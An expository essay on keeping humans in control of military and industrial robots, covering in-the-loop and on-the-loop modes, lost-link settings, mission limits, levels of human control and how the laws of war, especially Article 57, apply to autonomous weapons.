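# Human control of military and industrial robots: setting the mission, answering for the law and being able to stop the machine

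## What human control of a robot consists of

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them, at least partly without a person steering it. Every robot has some autonomy, which Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, defines as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. Armed forces use robots to keep watch, clear mines and attack. Industrial companies send them round refineries, offshore platforms and nuclear sites, often into places where heat, gas or radiation would endanger a worker. In all these settings people need to stay in control, which means that someone must define the robot's mission, someone must answer for its compliance with the law, and someone must be able to stop it.

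### The same duties in a plant and in the air

A member of the plant's staff defines the mission of ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot from the Swiss company ANYbotics, by guiding it through every task on its round. The robot then walks the round alone, and where its image analysis fails, it saves a photo for a person to read. The duty holder, the company or licensee legally responsible for safety at an industrial site, answers for what happens on the round. Manufacturers are keen to leave that responsibility with the duty holder. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), which cover a similar American robot, safe use depends on the customer following the documentation. Plants can also draw on the permit to work, a written authorisation that crews have long needed before starting a hazardous job. Offshore's *Yokogawa and ANYbotics partner to advance autonomous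 inspection robots* reports that the automation company Yokogawa is exploring ways to bring robot missions under the same permits.

Stopping such a robot is fairly easy. When Spot loses its connection, it sits down and powers off by default, according to Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service*, a guide for developers. Because this may happen somewhere nobody can reach, the company offers an alternative in which the robot walks back the way it came.

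The pilot of an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone, controls the aircraft and commands the mission while a second crew member operates the sensors and weapons, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet. For most of a flight, the Air Force says, the crew works over a satellite link from the continental United States. Other people may choose the target. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen writes that the drone crews' "customer" designated the targets in Afghanistan, and that a targeting process can occupy hundreds of people for months.

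A mission set by that many people is harder to answer for. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, records that the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. Stopping also works differently, because an aircraft cannot halt in mid-air. The Reaper's crew must instead be able to call off the attack.

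### Which action needs approval

Human control also varies by how closely a person takes part, which is usually described in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the robot cannot take a given action until a person approves it. Nahavandi (2017), in *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*, gives the example of the Patriot missile-defence system, which selects a target by rules that people wrote and fires only after its operator (the person who directs or supervises a robot during its task) confirms. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Nahavandi's example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships that finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles unaided and has an abort button for its supervisor.

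A person can also set limits in advance and let the robot act within them, without approving each action or supervising it live. Spot's owner, for example, sets how far the robot may walk when it returns by itself. Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, describes a far more serious case, in which software from the company Occam lets Ukrainian drones wait in cover inside a defined area and strike what advances into it. Occam's founder describes the human role as "front-loaded".

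Many writers call this arrangement "out of the loop". Schraagen objects that even a weapon of this kind has only what he calls bounded autonomy, because people have already programmed the target parameters and fixed the task, conditions and constraints. He is right, and this matters for deciding who answers for the result. But it does not resolve the ICRC's concern that whoever activates such a weapon does not know which target it will attack, or exactly when and where, since people have chosen only the kind of target and nobody has chosen the specific one.

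These modes apply to a machine's separate functions, not to the machine as a whole. A 2026 news report, *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system*, describes a Ukrainian drone that hunts other drones. The guidance system highlights a target, usually at up to 2 kilometres. The operator confirms the target by eye and presses a button, and the drone flies at it on its own. The pilot can still control thrust and detonate the drone remotely. In one flight, the attack needs approval, the steering runs by itself with a person watching, and the detonation can be manual.

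The mode of control can also change during a mission. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, report on drones that lock onto the image of a target and keep flying towards it after the pilot has lost contact. A person is on the loop during the approach while the link holds. Once it drops, only the limits set in advance remain, even though the software hasn't changed. Ukraine says a human must make any decision to strike, and a human does make it with these drones, but may have no way to reverse it.

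In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, uses adaptive cruise control to show that the label depends on which process is being described. A driver who steers and switches the system on is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping speed and distance. Descriptions of C-RAM, a land-based gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, also differ, though they may all refer to an operator pressing the same button. DiNapoli writes that a human operator certifies the target, which sounds like a human in the loop. Saxton lists C-RAM among the weapons that fire without a person approving each shot. Others, whom DiNapoli cites, hold that the operator has too little time to be in the loop at all.

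DiNapoli would have the US Department of Defense stop using the phrase "human in the loop". The department's policy does not depend on it, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the supposed requirement for a human in the loop a myth. But dropping the phrase entirely seems unnecessary. By itself, "a human in the loop" could mean a person who approves every shot or a person who approves the take-off. Scharre's remedy is to name the task, because someone can check a claim such as "human in the loop for firing, on the loop for flight".

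DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for the quality of the approval, and naming the action does not resolve this. A person who presses "fire" each time a red light comes on counts as much as one who understands the situation and could refuse. Telling them apart requires looking at what information the person receives and what effect the person's order has.

### From the operator to the motor

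The operator gives an order through a display and controls. A link carries it to the robot's controller, which sends it on to the actuators (the motors and other parts that move the robot). Information about the robot and its surroundings returns along the same path. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, another guide for developers, describes this path for Spot.

The operator's program, which may run on a tablet, first obtains a lease that gives it the right to command the robot. It then sets up a software stop, which turns off the robot's motor power if any registered device stops checking in or checks in without permitting the motors to run. While the check-ins continue, the operator can power the motors and send commands. The robot sends its camera images, battery charge, faults and foot positions, which the operator uses to choose the next command.

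Every stage can break, and the breaks look quite different from one another.

- Operator: control can pass to somebody whose settings differ. If one user enables the automatic return and another takes over, the return will not run until the second user enables it too. A program that stops renewing its lease loses its hold as well: under Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* the lease goes "stale" and another program can acquire it.
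- Display: a remote operator knows only what the sensors deliver. Spot's tablet warns of a camera fault, which helps with faults that the robot can detect.
- Link: it can be slow, or it can fail. A command takes 1.2 seconds to reach a Reaper by satellite, according to Wikipedia's *General Atomics MQ-9 Reaper*. At its cruising speed of 200 knots, about 103 metres a second, the aircraft covers some 120 metres in that time.
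- Controller: once the link is gone, the robot does whatever somebody configured it to do, which is its lost-link behaviour.
- Actuators: a stop is also a physical event. Abruptly cutting Spot's motor power makes it drop, so the company recommends letting it settle first.

Lost-link behaviour amounts to a set of orders that a person gives before knowing the circumstances. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* gives a sample policy for a Spot robot that has stopped receiving signals from its operator's program. After 10 seconds without contact, the robot records the event. After 15 it starts walking back, after 25 it shuts off motor power, and after 60 it turns itself off.

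Choosing those numbers is a decision about risk. A robot moving at 0.75 metres a second, the normal walking speed given in ANYbotics' *Meet ANYmal*, would cover 7.5 metres between the 15th second and the 25th. If that brings it back into range, a new check-in resets the timer; otherwise it stops where it is. A longer allowance gives it a better chance of getting back but also lets it walk further with nobody watching, possibly towards people. Boston Dynamics recommends keeping both the permitted distance and the stop timeout as low as possible, but says a strict timeout may prevent the return from working.

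### What a supervisor needs in order to intervene

According to the ICRC, effective supervision requires the operator to have continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so, such as a communication link or physical controls. Strength in two of these cannot make up for weakness in the third, because the operator must notice the problem, decide to intervene, and then act on the machine before the harm occurs.

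In August 2017, the crew of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* lost awareness of which controls were live. As DiNapoli recounts, steering control shifted by accident from the helm to a neighbouring station, and the confused crew let the ship turn into the path of a tanker in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died. The crew had working controls and minutes in which to use them, and according to the steering log, the neighbouring station held control throughout that time. The Navy first blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that the design of the touch-screen system had made the errors more likely. A robot's operator depends on a screen in the same way.

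Of the conditions for human control, time is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a robot walks at 0.75 metres a second towards a worker 3 metres away, and its own obstacle sensors do not stop it. It reaches the worker in 4 seconds. If the operator needs 2 seconds to notice and press the stop button, and the link adds half a second of delay, the robot receives the order after walking about 1.9 metres and has 1.1 metres left in which to come to rest. At twice the speed, it reaches the worker in 2 seconds, half a second before it receives the order. The same happens at the original speed if the operator spends an extra 2 seconds looking at another screen.

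Missile defence leaves an operator even less time to intervene. Saxton gives a figure of two or three seconds for a sea-skimming missile, so the Phalanx's abort button is useful mainly to someone who already has a reason to press it. The ICRC notes that air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate the system.

Enemies try to cut the link that lets a person intervene. Pavlov and Hunder describe jamming along the Ukrainian front as ubiquitous, and drone makers have responded in two ways that have very different effects on human control. One is to protect the link. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable have no radio signal to jam, so the pilot stays connected. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth.

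The other answer is to do without the link between drone and operator. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the success rate of drone strikes at around 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. The Singapore research school RSIS (2026) judges that Russian jamming has not kept pace with such drones, since a drone that needs no signal from its operator is immune to it. But without the link, the pilot cannot call off a strike, even if they see a civilian step into view ten seconds before impact.

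All three conditions are necessary, but they may not be enough. The ICRC warns of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it, and warns that taking over abruptly is sometimes more dangerous than waiting. An alert pilot with working controls can still crash by switching off the autopilot without knowing what it was doing.

### Why compare weapons with industrial robots

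The same conditions apply to a plant and an army, but an army is less likely to meet them. In a plant, the duty holder can usually keep people out of the robot's way, slow it down and let it stop, and in most cases an unfinished inspection hurts nobody. A weapon is meant to do harm, civilians may be nearby even if the commander doesn't want them there, and an opponent is constantly trying to cut the operator's link to the weapon. In 2018 the ICRC looked to civilian robotics for lessons for armed forces, and found that standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for supervision and for deactivation or a fail-safe.

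The autonomous weapons then in service mostly relied on something like an industrial plant's precautions. According to the ICRC, the great majority stayed in one place and fired at objects such as missiles, for limited periods, where few civilians were likely to be. The drones that Saxton describes drop the most important of those restrictions because they target people. Industry lacks its usual advantages behind thick shielding or far out at sea, where a robot can lose its link without any enemy interference and nobody may be able to walk in and retrieve it.

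## Setting the mission and choosing what the human decides

People exercise much of their control over a robot before it starts to move. This is clearest with an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, holds in a study with the ICRC that such a weapon's attack begins at activation. From then on, the weapon endangers everything in its area that fits its target description, even before its sensors detect anything. An inspection robot endangers far less, but the person who sends it out must also decide in advance most of what it will do where nobody is watching.

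### What the mission has to fix

A task such as "inspect the compressor hall" or "destroy the tanks approaching the bridge" leaves much undecided. Somebody still has to decide which objects the robot may act on, where, for how long and how many times, when it must stop, and who may change these limits.

For a weapon, the permitted targets matter most. The weapon attacks anything whose sensor readings match a target profile, a set of technical criteria such as heat, weight, speed or shape in an image. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the ICRC asks states to allow such weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other things become lawful targets only through their use, which can end. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries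 troops for a while but is carrying ordinary passengers again by the time of the strike. A tank seldom stops being a lawful target in this way, although its crew may surrender.

Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), point out that the wider the area a weapon operates in and the longer it operates, the less a commander (the person with military authority to order an attack) can predict what it will do. The *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), adds a cap on the number of engagements. It also asks states to ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, for example by learning during the mission, without a person stepping in.

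Abort conditions are harder to implement than to write. SIPRI describes fail-safe rules that a user can adjust before launch, so that the weapon stops, returns to a set place or destroys itself if it malfunctions or operates outside its permitted area or hours. A machine can check its position and the time fairly reliably. But a rule such as "abort if civilians appear" depends on how well the machine can recognise civilians, and if it could do that well, the mission would need fewer limits.

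A sensible rule is that anyone supervising the robot may tighten the limits, but only the person who set them may loosen them. The two invented missions below follow this rule, and all the figures are illustrative.

| | Drone search for tanks | Robot round at a gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Destroy tanks heading for a river crossing | Read 40 gauges and check for gas leaks |
| Permitted targets or objects | Tanks only; no wheeled vehicles, no people | Listed equipment, to photograph but not touch |
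| Area | A box of 4 by 5 km, without the village in its corner | A marked route, without the exclusion zone under a crane |
| Duration | 06:00 to 08:00 | 22:00 to 23:30 |
| Number of actions | Two attacks at most | One round, with one retry at each gauge |
| People expected | Few civilians before 08:00, then farm traffic | Six night workers, all aware of the route |
| Conditions for aborting | Lost position, exit from the box, the commander's order | Gas alarm, blocked path, low battery, the control room's order |
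| Who may loosen the limits | The commander | The person who issued the permit |

The plant's plan begins with a risk assessment, which lists what could go wrong on the route (a fall down a stairwell, a spark near leaking gas, a collision with a worker) and what would make each less likely. The permit to work then authorises the round for stated hours and lets the issuer check it against every other job in the same place. Workers close off the exclusion zone. Finally, the robot's operator tells the control room where the robot will be and how to stop it. This last step can fail at a shift change, when a controller who has not heard about the robot may send people onto its route.

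A commander starts from the target type, the search area and the time window, and applies the rules of engagement, the orders that set when and against whom troops may use force. The commander also needs an estimate of how many civilians to expect, partly because the law requires feasible precautions to spare them. This estimate is the weakest part of the military plan. A commander can declare an exclusion zone for ships and aircraft, or put up barriers and warning signs on land, but otherwise has to guess what civilians who don't know about the plan will do.

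### How much a tighter limit buys

An illustrative calculation shows why area and time deserve so much attention. Suppose a weapon with plenty of munitions meets 200 civilian vehicles during its mission and has a 0.5% chance of mistaking each one for a target. On average it makes 200 × 0.005 = 1 mistaken attack. The probability that it makes none is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the probability of at least one is about 63%.

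If the commander halves both the search area and the search time, and traffic is spread evenly, the weapon meets 50 vehicles instead of 200. The average falls to 0.25 mistaken attacks and the probability of at least one to 22%. The tighter limits take effect the same day. To get the same result over the original area and time, engineers would have to cut the error rate to about an eighth of a percent, and somebody would have to verify that rate under battlefield conditions.

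The weapon is still unsafe. With a 22% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle, it would do so in more than one mission in five. To keep that chance under 5%, it could meet no more than ten vehicles per mission.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake about one vehicle doesn't change the chance of a mistake about the next. Real errors cluster. A recognition system that has learned something wrong about one kind of van will keep making mistakes about that van, and low sun or snow can spoil a whole morning's images. These systems can also make mistakes that no planner would think of. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) cites tests in which they mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. An enemy who discovers such a weakness can trigger the error on purpose.

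Suppose the error rate is 5% on one day in ten, when the light is bad, and zero on the other nine. The long-run rate is still 0.5%, and with 200 vehicles the average is still one mistaken attack per mission. But all the mistaken attacks happen on the days with bad light, about ten per mission. Cutting the encounters to 50 lowers the probability of at least one mistaken attack only from 10% to 9%, though it reduces the number on a bad day to two or three.

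This is the best argument for capping the number of attacks. When errors cluster, a cap of two prevents ten mistaken strikes in one morning, because the weapon has to stop after the second and somebody has a reason to look at what it hit. If errors were independent, the cap would seem to add little to the limits on area and time. Clustering also makes a successful trial weak evidence of reliability, since even this weapon would be quite likely to have nine good days in a row.

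### How an obedient robot gets it wrong

The failures discussed so far were machine errors. A mission can also go wrong when the robot follows its orders exactly, and lowering its error rate does not prevent that.

A target profile may be too broad. One that describes a large lorry with a hot engine fits both army lorries and lorries full of grain. A weapon that attacks a grain lorry has then classified it correctly, so testing whether the weapon can tell lorries from other things would not reveal the problem. SIPRI singles out profiles that cover vehicles used by both soldiers and civilians, and would accept them only where somebody has reliably kept all civilian vehicles of that type out of the area. In the calculation above, such a profile raises the 0.5% to nearly 100% for every grain lorry in the box.

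A robot's map may be out of date. Planners can give a weapon a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and places where civilians are likely to be, but the list covers only what the planners knew when they compiled it. If a clinic has since moved into an empty warehouse, the weapon will treat the building as a warehouse. In a plant, a robot whose map shows yesterday's exclusion zone may walk under today's crane lift, and its obstacle sensors will detect nothing in its way because the load is hanging above it.

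The scene can also change after the mission starts. The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target, and it targets sources of radar signals. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that while the weapon is in the air, an enemy can drive a mobile radar from empty countryside to the neighbourhood of a school or hospital. The radar still fits the Harpy's target profile after the move. SIPRI gives the simpler example of a house that stops being a military objective when enemy troops move out.

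Better engineering can narrow the profile, and planners can update the map. To reduce the risk that the scene changes during the mission, they can shorten the mission or choose a place where little changes. If they can't do either, a person has to be able to see the change and act on it. It then starts to matter whether the machine needs that person's approval, is subject to their veto or operates under limits alone.

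### Approval, a veto, or limits alone

Approval and a veto differ mainly in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the robot needs approval, with a human in the loop, a distracted operator means a missed target or an unread gauge. If the operator only has a veto, with a human on the loop, the robot goes ahead. The choice should therefore depend on which mistake is worse. Approval makes more sense when the robot might hit a bus instead of an army lorry, since that is worse than letting the lorry escape, but a veto makes more sense when a missile might reach a crowded ship, since that is worse than firing at a harmless object over empty sea.

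Approval needs time and a working link. To use illustrative numbers again, if an operator needs 90 seconds to judge a request properly, 40 requests fill an hour. At 80 an hour, the operator has 45 seconds for each and will begin to approve them on trust. SIPRI argues, harshly but on the whole fairly, that a system whose human step amounts to rubber-stamping is really an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. Delay also undermines approval. SIPRI puts the gap between a user's decision and its execution at anything from milliseconds to minutes, and after several minutes the scene may no longer be the one the user judged.

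If the link fails completely, a robot that needs approval can do nothing further. During an inspection, stopping is usually the right response. In a battle, it may let the enemy win just by jamming the link, so armies have a strong motive, which industrial plants mostly lack, to stop requiring approval.

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, discuss the need for speed, with hypersonic missiles in mind. They call requiring the operator's approval "management by consent" and giving the operator a veto "management by exception". They prefer consent because it obliges the operator to stay engaged, except where the time available is close to zero. They work for a company that designs such control systems, and they propose experiments but report no results. Still, their preference agrees with research that SIPRI cites, in which people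 were far more mentally engaged when searching for something than when monitoring.

A veto suits events that happen too fast for a person to approve each one, provided that the targets are objects and the surroundings stay simple. SIPRI's example is the active protection systems on armoured vehicles, which shoot down incoming anti-tank missiles by themselves. The crew has no time to approve each shot, but it can switch the system off when the surroundings make it dangerous to use. A veto also suits the inspection robot, since nobody wants to approve its every step.

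Human control fails when the supervisor sees no reason to use it. Cowen and Williams imagine an unmanned boat with seaweed around its propeller. The automation raises the engine power to hold the boat's position, so everything looks normal to the supervisor until the engine reaches its limit and the boat suddenly fails. They call such automation brittle. A useful display would have shown how hard the system was working to hold the boat's position.

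Proper supervision also takes many people. A rule of thumb by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which SIPRI reproduces, is to have one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. Four drones with one weapon each would need 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 people. An army that wants one soldier to command forty drones is not planning this kind of supervision, even if its documents call the arrangement supervision.

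Limits set in advance don't depend on a communications link or an operator's attention after the start, but they do depend on the place staying as the planner expected. SIPRI concludes that human supervision seems necessary in "all but the most static and predictable" settings. It would waive supervision only for some weapons aimed at objects, where control over the weapon and its surroundings gives the user enough certainty that no protected person or thing is at risk.

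SIPRI observes that the landmine is arguably one of the oldest weapons of this type. Nobody can supervise a minefield, so armies fenced mines off and put up signs. These measures did not protect civilians well enough, and in 1997 states adopted a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The comparison is limited, because mines are much cruder than a drone that recognises tanks and have no timer to switch them off. But an army that relies on keeping people away from an unsupervised weapon is using the same approach that failed to protect civilians from mines.

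Jamming tends to cut the link in the same places where the scene changes fastest. Armies therefore have the most reason to do without supervision at the front line, even though civilians there have the most reason to want it. No choice of mode removes this conflict, but a commander can restrict what a weapon may do once it loses contact with its supervisor. For example, a drone that may search 20 square kilometres for two hours under a veto could, once the link drops, be allowed only to finish an attack on a target that a person has already confirmed, or to go home. Some missions will be lost as a result. If the plan skips this step, a jammed weapon will keep operating under limits that assume a supervisor is there.

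### Varying the control by weapon and use

People also disagree about how much planning should count as control. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* argues for counting decisions made long before an attack, such as a campaign planner's decision to allow a weapon to strike only in remote areas. The Dutch government similarly held that commanders exercise control in the "wider loop" when they plan the targeting. According to a UN transcript, Turkey does not want references to human control to be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase.

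Roff and Moyes object that a human decision at the strategic level does not satisfy the requirement. They say a human must judge each individual attack, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order. They admit that nobody has defined in practical terms where one attack ends and another begins, which weakens the rule for weapons that roam. Their argument is still the stronger one, because a planner's decision controls the result only while the facts behind it hold. Restricting a weapon to remote areas gives real control if it flies for ten minutes but rather little if it stays up for a day, because people travel through remote areas too.

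Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, accept part of the Dutch view. They say planning may be enough for "deliberate" targeting, in which commanders know in advance that a target exists and where it is. They consider planning largely unhelpful for "dynamic" targeting, in which forces pursue targets as they turn up. They also reject the opposite view, that every weapon needs the same strict control, because it would outlaw guns that shoot down incoming shells, even though these guns have raised little objection. They propose varying the control with the weapon and its use.

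Many states and campaigners seek meaningful human control, a standard under which a person has enough information, time and means to decide on the use of force. One proposal for making this standard more specific gives the person three jobs: to catch the machine's failures, to be someone a court can hold responsible, and to make sure that a moral agent takes any decision about life and death. Under the proposal, rules that set the level of control according to the weapon and its use would secure all three.

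The "if" part of a rule covers what the mission is (defence or attack, known or unknown targets, people or objects), where it takes place (above all, whether civilians are there) and how the weapon works. A weapon that loiters, learns or swarms is harder to predict and needs more human control. The "then" part sets one of five levels of human control, adapted from the work of the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

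| Level | Division of labour | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere |
| L3 | A program selects and a person must approve | Targets already chosen in planning; people or occupied vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
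| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto | Defence against objects only, such as incoming shells |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere, unless space and time are so tight that the choice is traceable to a person |

L1 to L3 have a human in the loop, L4 has a human on the loop, and L5 has only limits set in advance. The table follows the 2021 version. The earlier version allowed L4 for any purely defensive weapon, which could have included a sentry gun that shoots at people approaching a base.

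L1 and L2 are the default, and anything with less human control needs an exception that states have agreed on. Amoroso and Tamburrini compare this with an ICRC proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable by design, and to allow the rest under constraints such as supervision. The two approaches would treat many weapons alike but differ on a weapon that nobody foresaw. The ICRC's rules would allow it within the constraints, while the default rule would require L1 or L2 until states agreed otherwise. A plant with a permit system applies the same principle as the default rule, since workers need permission to start a hazardous job even if no rule forbids it.

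The Phalanx gun, used against missiles, fits the exception for L4. The Ukrainian drones that wait in cover and strike what advances would fail because they attack people, loiter, and operate with nobody approving or watching. Amoroso and Tamburrini count a salvo of missiles that divide "that specific line of enemy tanks" among themselves as L1 because a person has picked the tanks, although the salvo looks like L5.

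In one mode, Britain's Brimstone missile searches a "kill box" drawn by an operator and hits what it finds there. It cannot loiter, so the operator has to be fairly sure that targets are present. Amoroso and Tamburrini call it borderline but would still refuse the exception, because the missile, not the person, chooses which vehicle to hit. They can point to the Royal Air Force, which in 2007 urgently requested a version that let a person select the target by laser, since the purely autonomous one did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The request shows what one air force would accept in one campaign among civilians, but not that a kill box at sea containing only warships would be wrong.

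DiNapoli's objection to "human in the loop" also applies to the levels, because they set no minimum for the quality of the decision. An operator at L2 who picks from a bad list in five seconds ranks above one at L3 who studies a single target for ten minutes. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly answer this by requiring training and a system that can explain its suggestions in terms a person can follow.

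The slides *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021) contrast the approach based on levels of human control with one that sets general criteria for control of any weapon. One argument for such criteria is that they let people judge autonomous weapons by the same ethics as other weapons. Roff and Moyes list predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action, and accountability. These criteria cover the quality of human control, which the levels miss, but an officer launching a drone will find it much easier to establish whether a person must approve the target than whether the technology is "transparent". The two approaches work better together, with the level as the rule and the criteria as a test of whether the person is doing more than pressing a button.

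The exceptions depend on states agreeing on them, and in November 2026 American and Russian opposition kept states from agreeing even to start negotiating a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A government could adopt the scheme by itself, through its reviews of new weapons before it accepts them. Amoroso and Tamburrini allow for this but do not trust it much, because a government that writes its own exceptions can add another whenever it wants a weapon that fails the review.

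## Who answers for compliance with the laws of war

States have no treaty on autonomous weapons, but the laws of war already cover every attack that uses them. These laws, which lawyers call international humanitarian law, place duties on states and people, so a drone, like a rifle, cannot break them. If a drone destroys a minibus full of civilians, somebody has to work out which person broke which rule, and whether that person had the intent or knowledge that a criminal court requires. A state may well have broken the law even if none of its soldiers committed a crime.

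### What each rule asks of the person who launches

Three rules govern an attack. Distinction allows an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require the attacker to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes checking the target, choosing suitable weapons and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

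A soldier with a rifle can apply all three to one target just before firing. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon doesn't know which target it will strike. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the user must therefore judge, at activation, every strike the weapon could make anywhere in its area while it is active, and allow for any change a reasonable person could foresee. A commander who doesn't know what else might trigger the weapon is not allowed to activate it, because the attack would be indiscriminate.

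Distinction is hardest to apply in advance when the targets are people. A soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound becomes protected at once, perhaps seconds before the weapon strikes. The ICRC points out that to a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle can look much like one about to raise it. Human signals such as a white flag are ambiguous too, since the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules for wars between states, also requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. If a weapon fires once its software reaches a confidence score of, say, 80%, somebody has decided how much doubt to accept and ought to be able to defend the figure.

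Averaging civilian deaths across possible strikes can hide one that would be disproportionate. Suppose a drone is equally likely to find a tank in any of 20 places. Nobody lives near 19 of them, but the last is beside a market, where a strike would kill 40 civilians. The average is two civilian deaths per strike, which a commander might accept for a tank, but the drone could still strike beside the market. On the ICRC's reasoning, the commander must exclude the market from the search area or not launch.

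Australia, Britain, Germany and several other states hold that military advantage means the advantage of the attack as a whole, and the ICRC accepts this within limits. If loitering weapons strike several radars to bring down one air-defence system, the commander may count what each strike adds to that result. Strikes with no such connection need separate justification, so the commander could not justify the strike at the market by pointing to tanks destroyed in another valley that morning.

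Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, disputes that a human has to make these judgements. He argues that the law prescribes an analysis, which future weapons may perform as well as people do, or better. States have not agreed that the law requires a human to select each target. But Article 57 of the Protocol places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and they keep those duties even when a weapon sorts targets well. They still need grounds for trusting the weapon. According to SIPRI (2023), states and experts seem to agree that users need at least some knowledge of how the system works and how it will interact with its surroundings.

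### Whether the weapon needs a recall

Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and must not launch an attack that can be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit, and must pick the target that endangers civilians least when several offer a similar military advantage. The attacker must cancel or suspend the attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

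The article doesn't specify whether an attacker must use a weapon that can be recalled, or must only recall a weapon when that is possible. The history of weapons favours the second reading, since nobody can call back a shell or an arrow, and requiring a recall would have outlawed artillery. Jensen accepts that an attacker cannot cancel some attacks after launch, and says the duty lasts until then. Yet he also writes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the evidence comes from outside or from the weapon itself. The ICRC goes further and says a person should be able to monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time. Where that is impossible, the ICRC would require a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon, with a backup that deactivates it.

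The main difference between a loitering weapon and a shell is how long each stays in the air. A shell may fly for a minute. The Harpy NG, a version of Israel's radar-hunting Harpy, can stay up for nine hours, according to a description that Jensen quotes. Little can become apparent in a minute, but in nine hours the radar can move and a whole village can set out on the roads. The comparison with artillery is fair for a drone that flies for two minutes, but the comparison gets weaker with every hour after that.

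The words "becomes apparent" also leave a loophole. If nobody is watching, nothing becomes apparent, so on a literal reading a commander who does without a video link has less to answer for than one who keeps it. The ICRC replies that commanders must do everything feasible to gather information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack, and that instructions issued beforehand are not enough. This is sensible, but "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, and watching may not be feasible under heavy jamming.

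A better argument for a recall comes from an earlier step in Article 57, the choice of weapon. Suppose the commander has two models of the drone that searches for tanks near a river crossing, and only one keeps a link for aborting the attack. Villagers may start to flee through the search area while the drone is in the air. If the drone with the link would do the job as well, the commander should choose it, because the attack could then be called off to spare them. The ICRC adds that the rule may even require a weapon that is not autonomous.

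If jamming means that only a drone without a link will work, the duty to choose between weapons doesn't forbid using that drone. But the commander must still judge every possible strike in advance, and if the drone can't be recalled, this is realistic only for a small area and a short time. Current law therefore doesn't require every weapon to be recallable. An attack with a weapon that can't be recalled becomes harder to justify the longer the weapon flies and the closer civilians are.

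### Which states have these duties

The Dutch government lists 175 parties to the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, including Russia and Ukraine, so both sides in their war are bound by all of Article 57. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the protocol in 1977 but never ratified it. India, Israel and Türkiye are not on the list.

Customary law fills most of this gap. Its rules bind states, whether or not they have joined a treaty, because states generally follow them as law. The ICRC counts distinction and proportionality among these rules, along with a duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The United States has objected to the way the ICRC derived its list, so American lawyers do not treat the wording as settled. The wording matters because, for a weapon that cannot be recalled, "everything feasible"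 is a more suitable standard than the Protocol's unqualified instruction to cancel.

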